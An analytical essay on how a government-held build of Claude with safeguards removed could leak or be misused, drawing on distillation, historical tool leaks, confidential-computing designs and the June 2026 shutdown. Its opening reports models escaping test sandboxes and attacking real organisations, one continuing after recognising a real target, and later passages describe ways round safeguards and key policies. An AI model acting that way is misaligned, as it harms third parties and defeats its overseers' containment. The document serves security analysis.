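In 2026 several models got into real computer systems during security tests, without anyone intending it. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left an internet connection open, and nobody was watching the runs live, so incidents going back to April came to light only in July. One of the models carried on after recognising that its target was real. In late July AISI deliberately gave models internet access in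 a test, and some of them, mainly Mythos 5, took unauthorised action against real targets. None of these accounts describes any weights leaving, and Anthropic stated that Claude had not copied itself out in its three cases. The incidents are still relevant to a model with its safeguards removed, because Anthropic had switched off its external classifiers for the tests and believes that the safeguards on its public models would have stopped the attacks. A government that ran Claude without those classifiers, and connected it to tools and a network, would be relying on the same isolation and monitoring that failed here.

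### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, someone sends a large set of questions or tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone needing to see the stronger model's weights. The method works better if the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then also learn how to reach the results.

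Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but using it on a competitor's models is disputed. *Anthropic's Two-Front War* (jeev-jo, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of setting up more than 24,000 false accounts and collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked very different from a busy customer's.

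Three American security agencies took up the accusation on 8 September in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July.

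That is true, and distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones. People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several.

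#### How much a little-used build would expose

A stripped build with a few hundred users would answer far fewer questions than the public Claude, but it could still produce enough transcripts for distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves another model at programming, hacking or biology. A unit of 50 people who each made 20 requests a day would produce 10,000 transcripts in ten days.

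A cap on outgoing data would not help much either. Even if each transcript ran to 10,000 words, which is long, the whole collection would be about 600 megabytes. Under a cap of 100 megabytes a day, someone could send it out in six days, compared with 55 years for the weights.

Still, 10,000 transcripts would not reproduce Claude. The campaign Anthropic alleged was 1,600 times as large, and even that would have given the companies only some of the model's abilities. A thief would also need a good model to start from and the means to train it. To copy Claude's general programming skill, the thief would do better to buy answers from the public service, which offers far more of them with much less risk.

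The stripped build's answers would be valuable mainly on subjects that the public Claude refuses to discuss or that its classifiers block. On those subjects, a stolen transcript may be dangerous even if no one trains a model on it, because someone who wants to attack a particular system or make a particular pathogen may only need to read the answer.

To defend against distillation, Anthropic replaces the model's reasoning with a summary before users see it. With Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text that Claude writes between the steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts, these defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic does not yet consider the defences very robust against someone who deliberately tries to get round them. A government might also want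 the defences turned off, because an analyst who has to justify a conclusion may need to see the full reasoning.

A little-used build produces few answers, but that protects it less than the difficulty of obtaining them. Anyone with an account can collect answers from a public service, while an outsider seeking answers from a stripped build on a closed network would have to steal the stored transcripts or recruit a user. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs, as well as its weights, among the assets to protect.

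This conflicts with the defence against misuse. To catch an official who abuses the model, the department has to keep full records of what people asked and what the model replied. Those records are also the best available material for distillation, and they are small enough to copy in days. Deleting them early would protect the model's abilities but leave auditors with nothing to examine. If the department keeps them, it has to guard them as carefully as the weights, even though their smaller size makes them easier to steal.

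## How well secret tools and model weights have been kept

In 2016 Apple told a court that it could not guard a dangerous tool forever, and the government answered that Apple already guarded more valuable secrets. On 20 April, three weeks after a judge vacated the San Bernardino order, a CIA developer named Joshua Schulte copied the agency's archive of hacking tools. That August a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing National Security Agency (NSA) tools. These and later losses mostly support Apple's argument, but the leaked tools have more in common with an AI model than with GovtOS.

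### Vault 7

According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, Schulte had earlier that April given himself back administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. His managers noticed, warned him and moved administrator rights to another division. But he had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. He used it to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the whole development archive. Then he returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. According to the department, the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk.

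The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the agency's own failings. Developers shared administrator passwords, there was no effective control on removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were stored together where any user could reach them. The unit had also failed to prepare for the tools' exposure. Yet the network had passed its certification and met every agency requirement. A government site's compliance with the rules for secret information is therefore a weaker reason to trust it with a model whose safeguards have been removed.

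The CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not know about the theft.

It could not work out how much Schulte took, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. At one gigabit a second, the lower amount takes 24 minutes to copy and the upper one more than three days. If he did all the copying that evening, he probably took an amount nearer the lower estimate, unless his connection was much faster.

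A folder called Gold held the finished versions of the tools. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. Gold was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to take out. WikiLeaks had also kept publishing older code, even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. The case of Gold is some of the best evidence that size helps protect a file, and a large model's weights are about as big.

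But size gives little protection against a patient insider. SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up* describes Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who took secret material home over two decades. In August 2016 agents found 50 terabytes of it, equal to 25 models of two terabytes each, in his house, his car and an unlocked shed.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The agents raided Martin's home two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared, and they may have been looking for a connection. The authorities never publicly linked him to the group, which kept publishing while he was in custody. Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report of another theory, that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. The public still does not know who took the tools or when.

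The most damaging of the tools was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, by the security expert Schneier, says the US government found the flaw before 2014 and cites a Washington Post report that the NSA used the tool for more than five years. The tool may have stayed secret all that time, or somebody may have had a copy for years before the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017.

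Within a month, on 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. The US government blames North Korea. The British National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, forced five areas to divert emergency patients and caused an estimated 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. The disruption would have been worse if a researcher had not found a way to switch the program off that evening. The following month, Russia-linked hackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attacks.

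Microsoft had released a fix in March, but every infected health organisation either had not installed it or was running a version of Windows too old for regular support. The harm therefore depended on slow updating as well as on the leak.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to thieves taking Tomahawk missiles from the US military, as Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison fits the danger but is misleading about detection, because a military would notice a missing missile, whereas the CIA still had all its files after Schulte copied them. Copying model weights would also leave the originals in place.

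### The executive at Trenchant

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and selected allies. Over three years he stole eight components of such tools and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* values the sales at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and the loss to his employer at $35 million. His contracts with the broker included further payments for technical support.

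Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which the US Treasury sanctioned on 24 February 2026, the day of the sentence. The Treasury said the firm had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but did not publicly describe any attack that used them.

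The support contracts suggest that stolen weights would be easier to sell than exploits in one respect, because the buyer wouldn't need the seller's continuing help. Exploit buyers need that help when the target software changes, but a buyer with the machines to run Claude could use a stolen copy for years without it.

### Second-hand iPhone exploits

Apple warned in 2016 about a tool that could reach criminals. In 2025 criminals obtained a professional iPhone hacking kit, though Apple had not written any of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three sets of users that year. In February a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. By the summer a suspected Russian espionage group had planted the same code on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year a criminal group operating from China was using it on fake financial sites to steal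 cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit passed between them, but suspected a market in second-hand exploits.

The Coruna kit may have begun as an American government tool. Rocky Cole of the security firm iVerify called that "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The code contains notes in native-level English. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, found that Coruna is an updated version of software used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023. Russian officials had blamed that campaign on the NSA. This evidence doesn't prove who built the kit or who lost it.

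Coruna contained 23 exploits for versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, Apple fixed the newest browser flaw it used. The kit's owners may have guarded it less carefully, or sold it more readily, once it no longer worked on updated phones. A military might likewise be tempted to guard an AI model less carefully, or sell it, once it has a newer one.

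A later tool, DarkSword, spread while it was much newer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found several surveillance companies and suspected government hackers using it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. By late March 2026, a version was on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*, up to a quarter of all iPhones were still running iOS 18, the version DarkSword attacks.

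That article also quotes Adam Boynton, a manager at the device-management company Jamf, who was more optimistic. Because Coruna avoids phones that run the latest iOS or have Apple's strictest security setting switched on, he concluded that Apple's defences work. He is right about updated phones, but this doesn't help people who have not updated.

Coruna and DarkSword make Apple's fourth premise more plausible, because they show how easily such tools change hands. They also weaken its fifth premise, about the harm to iPhone users. Both kits could take over a phone when its owner opened a web page, which GovtOS could not have done. If tools this dangerous reach criminals anyway, GovtOS would have added less to the total danger than Apple suggested.

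### Wiretaps in the wrong hands

Outsiders can abuse an official capability without stealing it. In 2004 intruders planted software in telephone exchanges that Ericsson had supplied to Vodafone Greece. The exchanges had built-in wiretapping functions for the police, although Vodafone had not bought the system for controlling them. The intruders switched these functions on and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. They continued for months, until one of their updates interfered with text messages and engineers looked for the cause in early 2005.

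The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon did something similar on a larger scale. American officials disclosed in 2024 that it had broken into several US telephone companies. The FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Systems built for police surveillance could thus reveal its targets to a foreign state.

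The intruders in the Greek case could use the Ericsson exchanges' functions without stealing an exchange. A setting that switches off Claude's external classifiers could likewise be used without stealing the model. The Greek case also suggests that leaving such a setting in place is unsafe even when no authorised person is using it. An important difference is that a telephone exchange has to connect to the outside world to do its job, while a military can run a model on its own network.

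### LLaMA and Miqu

Two well-known leaks of model weights began with copies the developer had given to outsiders. Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The full set was a little over 200 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

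In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of his company's older models. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to its source, but the watermark did not prevent the upload.

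Neither leak led to any known disaster. LLaMA was well behind the best models of its day, and Meta openly released its successor that July. Mistral let people keep downloading Miqu. Both leaks are better evidence of how weights get out than of what happens next. In each case the developer did not control the machines that held the copy, which would also be true if Anthropic delivered a model with its safeguards removed to the government.

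Unlike an enthusiast on 4chan, a state that stole the weights of a leading model would want to use the model without alerting the developer, so the theft could stay unknown for years. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, their security incidents in 2026 involved people misusing models and models breaking into systems, and no weights were lost. That is mildly encouraging, but the companies' accounts cover only what they detected.

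### What stayed secret

Apple's software signing key is not known to have leaked, although it is among the most valuable secrets in the industry and Apple has used it for every version of iOS since the first iPhones. The government was therefore right that a company can keep something extremely dangerous secure for a long time.

The government had said that Apple could guard both its signing key and its source code, but Apple has guarded the source code less well. In February 2018 somebody posted the source code for iBoot, a program that runs when an iPhone starts, on GitHub. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that a low-level Apple employee had taken it in 2016 and shared it with a few friends. Apple answered that its security does not depend on keeping source code secret. That is a fair defence of the iPhone, but it doesn't support the argument that Apple could have guarded GovtOS.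 People at Apple have to read and change source code to do their work, so the company cannot lock it away as it can the signing key.

The method that opened the San Bernardino phone also stayed secret for five years, until the Washington Post reported in April 2021 that a small Australian company, Azimuth Security, had done the work for the FBI. This counts as a success, but keeping the secret was easier than the five years suggest. The attack began with a flaw in code from Mozilla, which Mozilla fixed within a month or two of the FBI's using it, so there was soon little left to steal.

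The defence contractor L3 bought Azimuth in 2018, and Azimuth became part of Trenchant. The people who had kept the FBI's secret thereby joined a business whose general manager later sold its tools to a Russian broker. A good record of keeping secrets is evidence about the people and procedures in place at the time, and either can change.

### Why the record gives no leak rate

Turning these cases into a probability would require knowing how many secrets there were, and agencies don't report the ones that weren't stolen. According to Schneier, the NSA's director said that the government reports 91% of the flaws it finds to the makers of the software. The other 9% would be a good starting point for counting secrets, but the total number of flaws isn't public.

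The count of losses is incomplete too. These losses became known because the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks wanted publicity and investigators caught Williams. A quiet theft becomes known only if somebody makes a mistake, so the worst failures may still be secret, as the successes are.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If *N* offices and companies each held a store of such tools, *K* losses became public over *T* years, and a fraction *d* of all losses ever becomes public, then the yearly chance that a store suffers a loss is about *K* / (*d* × *N* × *T*). The NSA, CIA and Trenchant cases are three public losses in the ten years from 2016 to 2025, so *K* = 3 and *T* = 10. The values of *N* and *d* below are guesses.

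| Number of stores | Share of losses that become public | Yearly chance per store | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | All | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | One in three | 9% | 38% |

None of these guesses is absurd, yet their results for a single year differ by a factor of thirty. The record is compatible with the 5% and 10% chances assumed in the worked example of a stolen model, but also with much lower and much higher figures. The calculation also uses the same chance for every store, although a network where people share passwords is surely more likely to lose its files than one where two people must approve each step.

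A clearance, a certified network or a senior position cannot be assumed to make the risk of a leak negligible, since each was present in at least one of these losses. The record also does not show that a leak is certain. Apple's "for ever" overstated how long a tool must stay secret, which is only until a fix or an equally good downloadable model makes it worthless to a thief.

### How a model compares

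The leaked tools worked for anyone who had them. A model would too, but GovtOS would not, so the cases above are weaker evidence about GovtOS than about a model.

| | Leaked hacking tools | GovtOS | Stripped build of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief would also need | A target with the flaw | The phone, or a new signature from Apple | Enough computing power |
| What use exposes | Often the code itself | Little, if the phone stays in custody | The model's answers |
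| Ease of carrying | A small file | A small file | Terabytes |
| What ends the thief's advantage | A fix that people install | A fix, or newer phones | Equally good downloadable models |

The model is easier to keep secret than an exploit while it is being used. An exploit has to run on the target's device, so every attack risks giving the target a copy. Google obtained Coruna by collecting what the attackers' websites sent to visiting iPhones. If Reuters' sources were right about the Shadow Brokers, the NSA also lost its tools because somebody had taken them out to use them. Claude can write an exploit or analyse a stolen document without its weights leaving the building, although a captured exploit might reveal something about the model's abilities.

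A model's size also makes it harder to steal. One of the modules that criminals loaded onto phones through Coruna takes up about 257 kilobytes, and a two-terabyte model is nearly eight million times as large. Williams could send his components over the internet without attracting much attention, but a model would be harder to send unnoticed. Its size offers no protection if staff can connect their own drives, as they could at the CIA.

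The comparison is less favourable for insiders. Schulte and Williams already had legitimate access, so better network security would not have kept them out. A model also needs administrators, but its users never have to handle the weights, whereas the CIA's developers worked directly on the files that Schulte stole. If a department gave thousands of analysts access to a model with its safeguards removed, but gave only a handful of administrators access to the weights, far fewer people would be able to steal the weights as insiders than to misuse the model.

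Contractors appear repeatedly in these cases: Martin, Williams, Mistral's customer, and the outside workers who reached Mythos Preview. The Pentagon already receives Claude partly through one of its main contractors, so an order for a version without safeguards could easily bring in another company with its own administrators and building. Each new holder has to be as careful as the last. DarkSword had several customers within months, and Meta sent LLaMA to so many people that it could not expect all of them to keep it secret. A single government site would be much safer, provided it remained the only holder.

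## Who holds the build, and what could tie it to one place and purpose

A government that orders a version of Claude without safeguards need not hold the file itself. The 2016 order would have let Apple keep GovtOS at its own premises and give the FBI remote access to the phone, and an AI developer could offer something similar. There are four main arrangements:

1. The developer runs the build on its own servers, and officials send requests to it.
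2. The developer runs it inside a cloud reserved for government work.
3. The government holds encrypted weights that only approved hardware can unlock.
4. The government holds the plain weights.

The developer would presumably keep a copy in every case, so the table lists who else could take one. An intruder who takes over someone's account can do whatever its owner could do with it.

| Where the build runs | Who else could copy the weights | Who could use it | Who could watch its use | Who could switch it off |
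|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Nobody | Officials with accounts | The developer | The developer, at once |
| Government cloud, run by the developer | The cloud's administrators, unless encryption shuts them out | Cleared officials | The developer's cleared staff and the government | Either of them |
| Approved hardware, encrypted weights | Whoever controls the key or can defeat the chip | Officials at the approved machines | The government | The government at once, the key-holder at the next restart |
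| Government machines, plain weights | Government administrators and contractors | Anyone they allow | The government | The government |

The military already uses Claude under something close to the last arrangement, though on machines that Amazon runs. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, the company cannot operate or reach any classifier or monitoring system there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program that records them cannot block anything. The scores could help the department catch an official who misuses the model if it assigns someone to read them.

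OpenAI chose the second arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates. Its cleared engineers work with the government, and its safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI says it does not supply models with their guardrails off, and that it can check independently whether the department respects its limits. This is the company's own account. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI claims full discretion over safety programs that might block one of those purposes, so these two parts of the agreement could conflict.

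The first arrangement creates no new copy of the weights, but officials would have to send secret questions to a company's servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a partial remedy. The user's device encrypts each question, and only a protected part of the server can decrypt it, so nobody at the developer can read the question or the answer. The developer would keep the weights and the off switch but could no longer monitor how officials used the model. A classifier might still run inside the protected part and block a request without showing it to anyone.

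### Encrypted weights and a chip that proves its state

The third arrangement is a form of device binding, which lets software or a model run only on identified hardware. It uses confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list delivery to a customer's own site among the uses of this technology, with the customer running a model whose weights it cannot read. Their design works roughly like this:

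1. The developer encrypts the weights. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so it can sit in fairly ordinary storage.
2. The developer and the customer agree on the program that will load and run the model. They record its measurement, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The customer's machine starts the program inside the trusted execution environment.
4. The hardware measures what it has started and signs a statement of the result. The signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, and the statement includes a public key that the program has just generated.
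5. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its approved list. If both are in order, it encrypts the key to the weights with the program's new public key and sends it over.
6. Only the program that generated the public key can open this reply. It decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

A large model runs mostly on graphics chips, so these need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's recent chips produce a signed report of their state and release the keys for their encrypted connections only after that report passes the check.

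All this proves that a genuine chip is running the approved program, but not where that chip is. To confine a build to one site, the key service would also need a list of individual chips, and somebody would have to make sure nobody moved them.

### How this differs from the iPhone's signature

Apple's installation server and the key service both answer a request from one machine with something only that machine can use. Apple's server sends an iPhone a signed package, and the key service sends an AI machine the key to the weights.

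They also share a weakness. A dishonest Apple employee could have added one more ECID to the list of phones to unlock, and an intruder could likewise add one more program to the list of programs that may have the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company. With a simple edit to the access policy, the thief could get permission to decrypt the weights without attacking any chip.

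Binding a model to one device is more brittle than binding GovtOS to one iPhone, even though the cryptography is much the same. An iPhone checks that software is approved before running it, so a thief with GovtOS would have had to get past that check on every phone they wanted to open. Computers have no such check for model weights, so a thief who extracts the unencrypted weights once can run them anywhere.

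### Who runs the key service

If the developer runs the key service, it can refuse to release the key, and the government depends on the developer whenever a machine restarts. If the government runs the service, officials could approve a program that writes the weights to a disk. The third arrangement would then give little more protection against the government than the fourth.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another option, in which the trusted execution environment generates the key and never releases it. RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this. It is hard to build because some current systems have no permanent storage for the protected program's key, so the program would have to keep running to retain it.

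A third party could also hold the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats the body that releases keys as a separate role from the model's owner, the customer and the people who run the machines. Or the system could require two key-holders to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of letting a thief get their key over some period, and a 1% chance on any given day of being unable or unwilling to release it. If they fail independently, requiring both keys cuts the risk of theft from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance that officials cannot start the model on a given day from 1% to about 2%. A military commander might well care more about the second risk.

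An isolated network makes this harder. Having no outside connection is the strongest defence against remote theft, but it also prevents a developer's key service from reaching the machine. The service would have to run inside the network, operated by either the developer's own cleared staff or the government.

### The limits of today's chips

Speed is a fairly small obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting the link between the main processor and the graphics chip slows a Llama model with eight billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. A leading model is much larger and runs on many chips, so the slowdown could be different.

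How well the chips protect the weights is less clear. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100, the first graphics chip to offer confidential computing on a large scale, did not encrypt its own memory or protect the direct links between chips. It reports that the next generation, the B100, encrypts both. *CloakLM* (2026) gives the same account of the links but not of the memory. It says both generations keep the weights unencrypted in memory and only control which programs may read them, because encrypting the memory would slow every calculation too much.

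The disagreement matters mainly for somebody who can take the machine apart, because access control should also stop a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that chip makers have recently given up resistance to physical attack to protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed. Researchers have shown, in an attack called TEE.Fail, that equipment attached between a processor and its memory can exploit this weakness. NVIDIA states that its system does not protect against physical attack, side channels (clues such as timing that leak from a running chip), or a corrupt administrator of the key service.

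Device binding is thus weakest against whoever has the machines, which in the third arrangement is the government or its contractor. A state that wanted to break its agreement and extract the weights would have privacy, time and good laboratories. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's top two security levels call for trusted execution environments with physical protection, which current designs mostly lack.

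Still, most thefts are not of this kind. Schulte, Martin and Williams all took files they could reach through their jobs, and none needed to open up a computer. If the CIA had encrypted its backups and kept the key in a service that Schulte could not control, his copy would have been useless. Encrypted weights are therefore a better choice than plain ones for a government site, even if the encryption would not stop the government itself.

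It would not cover every copy, either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup can defeat the scheme, and that a plain copy left over from training may be easier to steal than the protected one. They recommend destroying such copies or training inside a protected environment from the start. A developer that destroyed its copies of a helpful-only model would lose a tool it uses for other tests. If it kept them, the weights could leak from the developer even if the government's enclave worked perfectly.

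### Tying a model to a purpose

Device binding can also fix which program runs around the model. This partly solves the problem that external classifiers are not copied along with the weights. If the developer builds a classifier into the approved program, a customer who removes it changes the program's measurement, and the key service withholds the key. An order to remove only the cyber safeguards could then leave the biological ones in place on the government's own machines. The approved program could also record every request.

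The government would want to know what else the developer had put in the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting all parties read the source code and having each compile it separately. If the results match exactly, nobody has added anything extra. This works for the program but not for the weights, which nobody can read in the same way. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude with prompts that resemble real work and examines the answers, and it could keep doing so with weights it could not decrypt.

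A measurement cannot establish what a request is for. An analyst asking the model to summarise a person's movements over the past month would type the same words whether that person is a foreign suspect or an American the order does not cover. A classifier might catch some cases from the attached data, but in others only someone who knows the investigation could tell the difference.

OpenAI tries to limit what its model is used for by restricting where it runs. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on or near the weapon, which its cloud-only contract rules out. That seems right for a drone that has to work after losing its connection. But a weapon with a reliable connection could query a model in the cloud, so the restriction on location would have to be combined with classifiers and the terms of the contract.

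### The shutdown of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received a letter on 12 June imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban on foreign nationals applied even inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

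Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, and the government may have intended this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, drew the same conclusion in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*.

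The cause was a report by Amazon researchers. Despite Fable 5's safeguards, they had used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the federal testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes and asked for more.

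The government restored access in stages. It approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls altogether four days later. Lutnick's letter lifting them said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, DW reported, citing a copy seen by Reuters.

Anthropic ran the models itself, so it could change their safeguards and switch the models back on without touching a customer's computer. One of the models that reproduced the exploit was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot. Washington could not have had it withdrawn in the same way, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights.

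The same letter would not have worked on a model that Anthropic had delivered to a classified network either, because only the department could have shut it down. If the weights were encrypted, the key-holder could make every encrypted copy unusable by withholding or destroying the key. A machine that had already loaded the model would keep running it until the machine restarted, unless the approved program erased the weights after a set time, say a day, and requested the key again. These measures would not help if somebody had already extracted the unencrypted weights.

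Withdrawing a model, even a hosted one, only prevents further use. An attacker who obtained a working exploit on 11 June still had it on 13 June.

Sudden withdrawal also harms people who rely on the model. Mozilla had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one Firefox release, according to Scientific American. Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter against the June restrictions because defenders were losing this kind of help. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, called the restriction a "very blunt instrument" and expected it to put foreign customers off American suppliers. A hospital or bank can usually manage with an older model for three weeks, but a military unit in the middle of an operation might not be able to.

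### Official testers already get models with fewer safeguards

Governments can sometimes obtain a stripped build without an order. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says the aim is to find out what the models can do without safeguards.

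The published terms give little detail. The agreements are voluntary, they allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. NIST does not say who holds the weights during a test or what happens to the models afterwards, which are the most important terms for containment. A tester can do a great deal through a connection to the developer's servers, as Deloitte's panel did with Claude, but testing on a closed classified network would probably require the developer to copy the model onto it.

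British testers have had similar access. Anthropic names the UK's AISI among the bodies that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which requires the safeguards to be on. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was among the models that acted against real targets in AISI's July test, so official custody alone did not keep the models' actions within bounds.

In its June settlement with the government, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for the tests. If Anthropic provides that computing power on its own machines, at least some of the testing will follow the first arrangement.

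These precedents weaken one objection to a compelled build, because a developer that regularly gives the government models without safeguards can hardly argue that no official may ever have access to one. They are much weaker support for everyday military use, which would involve far more people than a test does. The developer can also end a voluntary arrangement if the terms become unacceptable, which it could not do under a compulsory order.

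### Who gets the off switch

The first arrangement best prevents additional copies, and it gives the developer the most power over the government's work. The third can give the developer similar power through the key. A government that has just had to compel a company is unlikely to want either arrangement.

The Pentagon has practical reasons for its position. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, it said Anthropic might disable or alter the model before or during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its lines. Michael also told the district court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its restrictions. Anthropic denied that it had ever asked for a role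 in approving operations. Whichever account is right, a military cannot easily plan around a supplier that might refuse during a battle, and it has good reason not to show a private company what it asks the model about its enemies.

The government's conduct in June adds to the case, because it showed how quickly a hosted model can become unavailable. The government wanted the switch used then, but four months earlier Hegseth had complained that a supplier might hold a veto. The two positions are consistent if the government wants to be the only one with a switch, which the fourth arrangement provides.

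Developers also have a good argument for being able to see how officials use the model. Without that access, a company has only its customer's word that officials are observing the limits in the contract or the order. OpenAI makes this argument against relying on usage policies alone, which it says other laboratories have done in national security work. A developer that can monitor use can also notice a stolen login or an unusual flood of requests, which the user's superiors may not want to look for.

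Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could neither see nor stop the Claude models on classified networks, which Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported as the absence of a "kill switch". But this also meant that Anthropic could do nothing to contain those models if somebody misused or copied them. Giving up control over delivered models also did not remove the suspicion about how the company would train the next one. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas set the kill switch aside and said the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

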